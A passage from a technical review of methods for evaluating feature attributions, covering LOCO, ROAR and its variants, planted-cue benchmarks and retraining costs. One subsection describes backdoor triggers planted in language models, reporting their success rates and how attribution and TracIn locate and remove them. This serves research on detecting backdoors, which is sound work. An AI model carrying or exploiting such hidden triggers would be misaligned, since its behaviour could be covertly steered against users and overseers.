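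They also list LOCO among the scores their tests can rank. This is reasonable for clearly important features, but LOCO scores near zero do not follow the normal distribution the tests assume. The tests also treat the trained models as fixed, so a confirmed ranking may change after retraining.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, measured how much SHAP rankings change in this way. They used 47 features of 5,964 medical supply shipments to predict whether each would travel by air or surface transport. They trained six kinds of model on 20 random splits of the data. For each pair of runs, they compared the lists of the five most important features by dividing the number of features the lists share by the number that appear in either.

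The top-five lists from different runs had an average overlap of 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks. Two lists with three features in common have an overlap of 0.43, so two runs of that network typically shared fewer than three of their top five. Correlations over the full ranking hid some of this instability. Rankings from different kinds of model had correlations of at least 0.83, mostly because the same features barely mattered in any of the models. Their top fives had an average overlap of only 0.44, and one pair of models shared a single top-five feature.

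The models' accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%. The linear model and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination country, while the more accurate tree models relied more on quantity, price and weight. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect differences in accuracy, and not only the Rashomon effect.

### Reliance across all good models

Fisher and colleagues' model class reliance measures how much the Rashomon effect can change a feature's importance. The analyst chooses a class of models and a tolerance, keeps every model whose loss is within that tolerance of the best one, and reports the lowest and highest reliance on the feature among them. Fisher and colleagues define reliance as the error after shuffling the feature divided by the original error, but the difference between the two errors can be used instead.

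In the example with *X*₁ and *X*₂, the best linear model has a squared error of 1. Suppose the analyst accepts any linear model with an error of up to 1.05. Both 0.5*X*₁ + 0.5*X*₂ and 1.5*X*₁ − 0.5*X*₂ have an error of exactly 1.05, but the permutation importance of *X*₁ is 0.55 in the first and 4.35 in the second, compared with 2 in the best model. The importance of *X*₂ ranges from about −0.02 to 0.45, so a good model can rely noticeably on a feature whose LOCO score is zero.

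The lower limit for *X*₁ falls to zero when the tolerance reaches 0.19, the LOCO score of *X*₁, because the model retrained without *X*₁ then counts as good enough. LOCO thus shows how much accuracy an analyst must give up to avoid relying on *X*₁ at all, but it gives no upper limit for *X*₁.

For linear models, an analyst can calculate both limits. For neural networks, searching among all good models is much harder, so analysts often retrain several times and report the spread of scores instead. That spread covers only the models that training tends to produce, so it may be much narrower than the true range.

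## Can removing inputs and retraining test an attribution method?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model uses. An importance score can be stable from run to run and still be unfaithful. Faithfulness is hard to check because researchers don't already know what a neural network uses. Most tests therefore delete inputs. If a method has found the pixels that matter, deleting them should lower accuracy more than deleting others.

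The test that needs the least computation runs the same model on the damaged images, but accuracy may then fall only because the images look unlike those the model was trained on. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, and replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. The network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on similarly damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the fall to 0.5% came mainly from extrapolation.

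### The ROAR procedure

Their alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model on the original images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the 10% of pixels with the highest scores with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training images and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
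5. Do the same with a random ranking of the pixels and compare the two curves.

A method scores better the further its curve falls below the random one. LOCO deletes the same column from every row, whereas ROAR deletes different pixels from each image. This difference causes several of the problems below.

Sara Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began deleting the four informative features.

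They count the result without retraining as an error, but whether it is one depends on what the test is for. All 16 features in their data share a noise term that is typically ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. Deleting the 12 broke this subtraction, so the test without retraining correctly showed that this particular model relied on them. After retraining, the model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so ROAR was also correct in showing that the 12 were dispensable.

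### What the 2018 experiments found

The main experiments covered 18 attribution methods and three image collections: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Sara Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. As a further control, they used a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image without using a trained model.

The popular methods plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals) did worse than random deletion on every dataset and at every deletion level, and none beat the edge filter. All three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

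SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, also did worse than random. Two variants did far better than random on all three collections: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Squaring a single attribution gave only a small improvement, so squaring alone does not explain it. Sara Hooker and colleagues could not explain the gain, but noticed that the two successful methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels scattered over the image.

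They also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest. Here a good method should preserve accuracy. All the methods gave similar accuracy, so the test did little to show which was best. This is probably because the random baseline reached 63.53% accuracy with only a tenth of the pixels, so almost any choice of pixels to keep will do fairly well.

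### Redundant inputs

A faithful method can fail ROAR when inputs overlap. Suppose a model classifies the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." as positive because of the word "great". A faithful attribution ranks "great" first, but a model retrained without it can use "liked" instead and lose no accuracy. Columns *A* and *B* cause the same problem. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that testing at several levels of removal would expose it, because accuracy would drop sharply once all the redundant inputs were removed.

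Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, considered that insufficient. They argued that a ROAR curve clearly below the random one shows some faithfulness, but any other curve is inconclusive. Their Recursive ROAR recomputes the attribution after each round of retraining. It masks the top 10% of words, retrains, scores the remaining words with the new model, masks the next 10%, and so on. Once "great" has been masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" first in the next round.

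A test of Recursive ROAR reused the artificial data with 16 features and took a linear model's weights as the attribution. Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as removing the four informative features first, which is the correct order. Ordinary ROAR produced a worse curve.

They then tested four attribution methods on eight text datasets with two kinds of model, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads words in sequence) and RoBERTa (a pretrained transformer). Their summary score measures the area between the random curve and the method's curve. A score of 0% means the method did no better than random, and 100% means performance dropped immediately to its level with every word masked.

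No method was best throughout. On the task of predicting whether one sentence follows from another, the LSTM's attention weights (the weight it places on each word) scored 36.5% and Integrated Gradients scored −13.9%. The order reversed on sentences from film reviews, where attention scored 15.7% and Integrated Gradients scored 37.8%. The scores also depended on the model. With RoBERTa instead of the LSTM, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% on the sentence-pair task. A ranking of attribution methods from one benchmark therefore may not hold for another model or task.

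Recursion does not remove every redundancy. If "great" and "liked" both fall outside the top 10% in one round, or if a review contains many synonyms, some redundancy will remain for several rounds. Madsen and colleagues checked this by masking one word at a time, which changed the numbers but not their conclusions.

### A different model from the one explained

ROAR takes attributions from one model but measures accuracy on other models, which are retrained without the inputs ranked most important. Sara Hooker and colleagues argue that the test is still meaningful because, if accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This argument is reasonable for the deleted inputs as a group, but it can fail for individual inputs.

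In this example, the features *A*, *B* and *C* are coin flips coded +1 or −1. *B* is a copy of *A*, and *C* is independent. The outcome is 3*A* + *C*, and the trained model computes exactly that without using *B*. The table shows the results of deleting two features chosen by each version of SHAP.

| Attribution | Average absolute scores of *A*, *B*, *C* | First two deleted | Squared error after retraining |
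|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, marginal | 3, 0, 1 | *A* and *C* | 1 |
| SHAP, conditional | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | *A* and *B* | 9 |

Conditional SHAP scores much higher on ROAR than marginal SHAP, although it attributes importance to a column the model does not use. In the terms of the earlier dispute, ROAR gives higher scores to attributions that are true to the data. Recursive ROAR would remove the difference if it deleted one feature at a time, because the model retrained without *A* computes 3*B* + *C*, and marginal SHAP then ranks *B* first.

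But the later attributions then describe the retrained models rather than the original. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a method on a model architecture, not on any single trained model. An auditor therefore cannot use either version of ROAR to check whether a particular explanation of a bank's model is accurate.

### The shape of the mask can reveal the label

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR deletes it and leaves a grey patch on that side. A retrained network can tell the side from the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and the method gets a bad score even though it marked the object correctly.

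They tested how much this matters on real images using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show which pixels a method selected but not the pixel values. With some methods' masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Filling the removed pixels with one fixed colour makes such masks easy to recover, and a small network trained to find the filled pixels made almost no mistakes.

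Text has the same problem. If an attribution method marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, masking removes the word from negative reviews only. Wherever "bad" is still visible, the review is probably positive. Madsen and colleagues point out that this leakage can only make a method look less faithful. It can still change how two methods rank if one leaks more than the other. Leakage may also explain part of the 2018 results, because a random mask contains no information about the label and an attribution mask often does.

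Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in a method called L2X, which trains one network to select pixels and a second to classify the image from those pixels. On handwritten digits, L2X selected a single pixel per image and still reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel contains very little information about a digit, but its position can encode the class, for example with one position for 3s and another for 7s. The selecting network had classified the image itself and passed the answer to the second network. ROAR would not expose this, because a retrained model can learn the same code.

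Their solution, EVAL-X, trains a single evaluator on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of what the image shows. The evaluator therefore can't learn to infer labels from which pixels are hidden. When it classified digits from the pixels L2X had selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. For REAL-X, the researchers' own selection method, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

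The evaluator's training images nearly always have between 350 and 434 of their 784 pixels visible, because pixels are hidden at random. An image with one visible pixel is therefore unlike anything the evaluator was trained on, which is the problem that retraining was supposed to solve. This hardly affects the conclusion about L2X, since no classifier could legitimately do well from one pixel. It matters more when a method selects, say, 50 pixels and gets a middling score.

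Rong and colleagues still deleted pixels but changed how they filled them in. Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging.

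The study compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, deleting either the most important or the least important pixels first. A good method should do well in both tests. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two rankings of methods had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. For example, in a comparison of four methods using the fixed colour, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked last when the most important pixels were deleted first and best when the least important were. With the new filling, it ranked best in both orders, so its poor ROAR score depended on the colour of the patches.

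The filled images also looked normal enough that retraining made little difference. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of deletion, compared with 0.15 or 0.09 when the filling was a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. This shortcut relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it does not extend to columns in a table or words in a sentence. The agreement between rankings shows that the test is consistent, but not that it measures faithfulness.

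### Blurring a map improves its score

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows that an attribution map can score better on ROAR while containing less information about the model. The proof uses an image with two pixels, each randomly black or white, where the label is the value of the first pixel. The attribution points to one of the two pixels with equal probability, depending on the model. ROAR deletes that pixel, so half the time the first pixel remains and still gives the label. An attribution that always points to the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it scores better because deleting that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

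A model relying on the second pixel would be a useless classifier. This makes the problem with ROAR clearer, because a faithful explanation of a bad model gets a bad score.

To test whether this happens in practice, they varied the shape of the deleted area. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, they deleted either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, without using a model to choose either.

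| Share of the image deleted | Accuracy after deleting random pixels | Accuracy after deleting a random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a large missing region, such as an animal's head and wing. The test should therefore favour attribution methods that produce smooth, connected maps, regardless of how well those maps show what the model depends on.

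Song and colleagues tested this by blurring the maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. They compared nine kinds of map at three deletion levels on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A standard blur lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of the 81 comparisons. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby did so in 74. The results were almost the same with ROAD, where the two filters improved the score in 78 and 76 comparisons, so better filling does not solve this problem. Some of the differences were small, and the effect was strongest on the bird photographs in CUB-200.

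Smoothness also predicted the scores of unblurred maps. For each dataset and deletion level, a linear fit to total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring values in a map differ, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy across methods.

Earlier results showed signs of this. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) used ROAR to compare their method with others. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth maps, beat their detailed maps, and only a smoother version of their method beat Grad-CAM. They suggested that grainy maps leave parts of an object visible, while smooth maps cover it completely. The 2018 results fit this explanation, since SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad deleted whole objects.

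Blurring may improve a map, because a network that recognises a bird by its beak responds to a group of pixels, and a blurred map may mark the beak better than a speckled one. But the random rectangle is placed without regard to what the network uses, and it still does much better than random pixels. Random pixels are therefore too easy a baseline for a smooth map, and random patches with the same smoothness would be fairer. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside every ROAR score.

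### Shifting images instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting pixels at all. ROAR either keeps a pixel or deletes it, so it uses the order of the attribution scores but not their sizes. GOAR instead subtracts increasing amounts of the attribution map from the image. It then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the unnatural patterns this leaves, and retrains.

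One test with 64 features added increasing noise to an attribution known to be correct. ROAR and ROAD gave the same curve at every noise level, while GOAR gave worse scores to noisier attributions. Without its diffusion step, GOAR had a leakage problem like ROAR's, and every attribution method appeared worse than random.

GOAR treats an attribution as a direction in which to move the image, which suits gradients better than it suits scores meant only for ranking. Gradients and SmoothGrad did consistently well in its tests on real data. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable for ranking them. Their method also needs a diffusion model for each kind of data, and they list the amount of computation it needs as a major limitation.

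### A test on tabular data

Two of these problems disappear when the inputs are columns in a table. Every row loses the same columns, so the pattern of deletion contains no information about the label, and there is no attribution map to blur.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, September 2026) applied ROAR to models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. It used two datasets from the tutoring platform ASSISTments. The 2012 dataset has about 2.6 million answers from 18,022 students, and the 2009 dataset has 241,212 answers from 2,062 students. Each answer had 13 features, such as the problem's difficulty, the student's earlier accuracy and the response time.

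They trained boosted trees and ranked the features with TreeSHAP, a fast, exact form of SHAP for tree models. They then deleted the top features, retrained, and measured the AUC on students whose data was not used for training or ranking. For comparison, they deleted the same number of features at random, using ten random draws each time. With all 13 features, the AUC was 0.777 on the 2012 data and 0.786 on the 2009 data, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

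| Features deleted | 2012, top TreeSHAP features | 2012, random features | 2009, top TreeSHAP features | 2009, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.766 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.627 | 0.730 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.710 |

Deleting the top features did more damage than random deletion at every step, with all three random seeds and on both datasets. For a single feature, the gap is only about twice the standard deviation across the random draws, so the evidence comes mainly from the whole series of deletions.

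Random deletion is easy to beat, so Padi and colleagues also tested two other rankings. Permutation importance did about as well as TreeSHAP. On the 2012 data, it lowered the AUC more than TreeSHAP with seven features deleted (0.586 against 0.632) and less with five (0.668 against 0.647). Split gain, which adds up how much each feature improves the trees during training, was also close in most cases, although deleting its top-ranked feature on the 2009 data did less damage than deleting a random feature did on average. The experiment therefore supports using a sensible ranking, but gives little reason to prefer TreeSHAP over permutation importance.

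ROAR also exposed a bug in an early version of the difficulty feature, which accidentally encoded each row's own answer. The trees memorised it in training, and the AUC on new students dropped from about 0.77 to 0.63. TreeSHAP gave the faulty feature 36% of the total importance, which fairly described what the model used. But the ranking failed the remove-and-retrain test, and passed once the researchers corrected the feature. A low ROAR score can therefore indicate a fault in the data or the model, even when the attribution is accurate.

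### What a ROAR score supports

If deleting a method's top inputs lowers retrained accuracy more than random deletion does, those inputs together carry information that the remaining ones cannot replace, at least for that training procedure. For a table, this helps show which columns to keep, but it does not show that the original model relied on each of them, as with column *B*. The evidence is weaker for images because a random rectangle would also pass this test. Deleting the method's top pixels should therefore also lower accuracy more than deleting random patches that are as smooth as the method's own maps.

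A score no better than random is much weaker evidence. The ranking may be wrong, but the inputs may also be redundant, the masks may leak the label, or the top-ranked inputs may be too scattered for their removal to hide anything. So the poor results of Integrated Gradients in 2018 don't show that the method fails in general. When tested on RoBERTa with Recursive ROAR, it scored above random on seven of the eight text datasets.

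Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is the most faithful. This is unsurprising, given how much the filling colour and the smoothness of the maps can change a ranking. A claim that one method beats another is worth little unless the ranking holds when the filling changes and when the maps are equally smooth. Even then, the claim describes the methods' average performance over retrained models. To check an attribution against one particular model, researchers need to know what that model uses, for example by planting the dependence themselves.

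## Do post-hoc methods find a dependence planted on purpose?

Researchers can build a model whose most important input they already know. They add an artificial cue, such as a watermark or an invented word, to the training data so that the cue predicts the label. If the trained model relies on the cue, a faithful attribution should point to it. Unlike ROAR, this method tests an attribution on the same model it explains.

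### Making sure the model uses the cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out the procedure for text:

1. Choose a type of cue, such as an invented word that gives away the label.
2. Insert the cue into copies of real examples, label each copy as the cue dictates, and add the copies to the training data.
3. Train one model on the extended data and another of the same kind on the original data.
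4. Test both models on new examples that all contain the cue and have labels that follow it.
5. Score the words in these examples with each attribution method, and check whether the cue ranks first.

In step 4, the models trained with the cue were right at least 99.7% of the time. The models trained without it scored 50%, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the examples revealed the label.

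In ordinary data, a model can ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly if something else predicts it too. Yilun Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier test that paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds. A model trained on those images could recognise the class from either the animal or the background alone, so it was unclear which one an attribution should highlight. They therefore reassign the labels at random before adding the cue. With two classes, if each image keeps its original label with probability 0.7, a model that ignores the cue can expect at most 70% accuracy, and at 0.5 it can only guess, so a model that does much better must be using the cue.

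### Objects and watermarks in images

Yang and Kim (2019) compared attributions between models in an early experiment, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Deleting the objects reduced the first network's accuracy to 9.7%, about the rate for guessing among ten classes, while the second network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore give the objects far more importance in the first network. Of the methods that produce heat maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. In a related test, Guided Backprop outlined the edges of a pasted dog almost regardless of how much the network relied on the dog.

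Yang and Kim also added a dog that they had adjusted until it barely changed the network's output. Most methods still changed the importance they gave that region by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did better.

Yilun Zhou and colleagues used a stricter standard. They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species with random labels and one of five cues, such as a watermark or a blurred edge. In the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the importance should have fallen on the region where the cue could appear. No method consistently placed it there. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the image. Methods often detected a watermark better when the prediction depended on its presence than when it depended on its absence.

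Some of the remaining 31% may be accurate. High accuracy limits how often other pixels change the network's decision, but not how much they change its underlying score. A network trained on random labels may also have memorised details of its training images. But this is unlikely to explain why the results varied so much with the type of cue.

The same study tested attention weights on beer reviews. It again assigned the labels at random, then replaced every "a", "an" and "the" with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. The model exceeded 97% accuracy, yet only 8.6% of its attention fell on these words, which made up 7.9% of the text. This is probably because the model processes the words in sequence before applying attention, so its representation of a neighbouring word can already contain information about the article. The attention on a word's position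 therefore does not measure how much the model relies on that word.

### Cues the user does not suspect

Users of attribution methods often don't know what cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They kept models where more than 85% switched, and compared them with normal models where fewer than 10% did.

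The table gives their results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. Each number measures how visually similar two maps are, where 1 means identical. The first two columns compare a method's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The last column compares the two models' maps of images without a tag.

| Method | Model that uses the tag | Normal model | The two models on untagged images |
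|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model used it, but they also marked it substantially when the model did not. Guided Backprop was the best at finding the tag but also gave the strongest false alarms. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

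Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that maps of untagged images don't reveal the problem, but the last column is weak evidence for this. On their scale, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps did differ for three of the methods. Without a comparison between two normal models, it is unclear how much maps differ anyway.

Their experiment with 200 people is more convincing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating of a model that relied on a planted cue was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been warned and saw scores from TCAV, which tests a concept the user names.

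A user who knows which cue to test for hardly needs an attribution method, because they can add the cue to some images and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues did this to confirm that their models relied on the cue. Attribution would be most useful for finding cues that nobody has thought of, but the evidence that it works is weakest for those cues.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that attribution maps contain information about the dependence even if people cannot see it. They trained 100 models that relied on a cue and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their attribution maps. Given Integrated Gradients maps from models it had not seen, the classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time on simple 3D shapes and 72% to 83% of the time on 2D shapes. On the 3D shapes, it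 did almost as well when the images lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes.

This shows that a cue can leave traces throughout a model's attributions. It does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown cue, because the classifier learned from models trained with and without that particular cue, and an auditor would need to know the cue to produce those models.

### Planted words and triggers in language models

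Bastings and colleagues tested attribution on LSTMs and on BERT, the pretrained transformer from which RoBERTa was developed. Their cues included single invented words and pairs of words whose order determined the label. The table shows the share of cue words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
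|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder-word reference | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the analyst must reduce to one score. Using its vector length as the score found nearly every cue word in BERT, while using its mean missed more than half. The best method for BERT found only about half of the ordered pairs in the LSTM. These results come from one training run per model, so small differences may come from the random seed, but the gaps here are large.

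Newer experiments use subtler cues. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, changed actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews. Although only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%.

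Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores could be used to distinguish the planted name from a random name in the same review. LIME did this better than Integrated Gradients. Their own method, which traces the label information that the model's attention heads collect from each word, was about as good as LIME by one measure and better by another. It needs one run of the model per review, while LIME needs 3,000. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the damage done by misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6, which confirms that those heads mattered. However, they designed the method after studying how these models process these names, so it had an advantage in the comparison.

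Simple triggers can be easy to find. In *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), rare letter strings such as "tq", planted in BERT's training data, received much higher scores than ordinary words. Conditional triggers are harder to find. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted one that worked only in certain prompts, where it succeeded 80.9% of the time, and used TracIn to look for the training examples responsible. TracIn compares the gradients of training examples with the gradient of the behaviour to be explained. On a scale where 1 means that all the planted examples rank first, it scored 0.872 when the behaviour was defined as the model's score for the answer, but 0.481 when defined as the loss on the response. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest under the first definition cut the trigger's success rate to about 5% and hardly affected accuracy on clean prompts.

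This is the strongest of the recent tests because it checks the ranking by removing what it identified. Without such a check, a high score can be misleading. For example, *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined triggers linked to French output and found that an internal feature could score highly because it helped produce French, even when changing it did not control the triggered behaviour.

### Models whose importances can be read off

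Some models are simple enough for an analyst to read the importances directly. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used an explainable boosting machine to predict which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. This type of model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a term for some pairs of features. They applied post-hoc methods to the model as if they could not see inside it, and compared the resulting rankings with the exact ranking read from the model.

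On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, KernelSHAP's rank agreement with the exact answer rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500. At 0.870, about 93% of feature pairs are in the right order. LIME's agreement stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. LIME found about six of the true top ten features, an overlap score of 0.45.

More computation helped KernelSHAP but not LIME. Part of the remaining gap may come from different definitions of importance. The boosting machine gives the joint effect of two features its own term, while SHAP divides that effect between the two features. TreeSHAP reached 0.884, but it was applied to a different model (boosted trees), so its disagreement with the exact ranking may also reflect real differences between the models.

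The same study used retraining to measure how much prediction from the data depended on two suspicious features: an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease, and a chest scan. Both often follow a heart attack, so they are of little use for screening. Retraining without them lowered the AUC by about 0.05 in all ten kinds of model.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) generate synthetic features from known distributions, so they can calculate exact Shapley values and compare a method's scores with them. This comparison measures how well a method approximates Shapley values, but not whether Shapley values answer the user's question.

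### Are planted cues too simple?

The main objection to these experiments is that natural cues are less obvious than a watermark or an invented word, since they may be faint, spread over many inputs, or only loosely related to the label. *AttributionLab* (2023), which also tests attribution in artificial settings, concedes that such settings may look primitive but defends them as a controlled check before a method goes into use. Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

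If that is right, failures are more informative than successes. The results on text support this, because passing the simplest test was a poor guide to passing the next one. Multiplying the gradient by the input found every single-word cue in the LSTMs, but on long film reviews it found only 35% of the cue words when the label depended on two words together.

Which tests are easy depends on the model. Gradient length failed on ordered pairs in the LSTM but was almost perfect on the same pairs in BERT. A method's failure is therefore good evidence against using it on similar models, but only weak evidence against using it on others.

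Researchers can also make planted cues more realistic. Eshuijs and colleagues found that a name that appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and matched the label 80% of the time reduced accuracy by 4 percentage points. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the share of dog photographs that contained a coloured patch, and the attribution on the patch rose as the model relied on it more.

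A more serious limitation is that most of these cues are unrelated to the other inputs. No other pixel or word can replace them, so explanations of the model and explanations of the data should highlight the same thing. This makes the right answer clear, but it leaves correlated features untested, and attribution methods disagree most over those. Planting a cue along with an imperfect copy of it would test the methods better, provided the researchers first established which of the two the model used.

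Yilun Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis. Developers plant a known cue in their own data, train their own kind of model on it, and check that the attribution method they plan to use can find the cue. This requires at least one extra training run, but developers don't have to assume that a result for one kind of model applies to another.

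## How can the cost of retraining for each feature be cut?

It is easy to underestimate how much computation LOCO takes, because the numbers of models, row blocks and seeds multiply. Suppose an analyst has 100 features, cross-fits with five blocks of rows, and trains every model with five seeds to average out seed noise. One full model and 100 reduced models, each trained 25 times, take 101 × 25 = 2,525 training runs. On one machine, that takes 42 hours at one minute per run, or 105 days at one hour per run. Running the models in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

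Permutation importance needs one training run. Shuffling each feature ten times on 1,000 test rows then takes about a million predictions, which requires little compute for most tabular models. Getting the same protection against an unlucky split or seed would mean training the full model 25 times, still only about a hundredth of LOCO's runs.

LOCO can require even more training runs. Trying ten settings with five-fold cross-validation adds 50 runs for each model the analyst tunes separately. Scoring interactions requires a model for each pair of features, or 4,950 models for 100 features.

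Computing Shapley values by refitting takes the most computation, because every subset of features needs its own model. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ subsets, so the analyst has to sample them. The error from sampling *m* subsets shrinks as 1/√*m*, while the error from having only *n* rows shrinks as 1/√*n*. If *n* grows and *m* doesn't, the sampling error from the subsets soon dominates and the extra rows are wasted, so *m* has to grow in proportion to *n*. Ten times as many rows then means ten times as many models, each trained on ten times as much data, so the total computation rises about a hundredfold.

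### Lazy estimation

Mean replacement is cheap but gives the network no chance to adjust to the missing feature. Gao and colleagues calculate an approximate adjustment instead of training for it:

1. Train the full network once. Call its weights θ.
2. Set feature *j* to its average in every training row, run the network, and record the errors it now makes.
3. For each of these rows, compute the gradient of the output with respect to every weight. (The gradient methods described earlier use gradients with respect to the inputs.)
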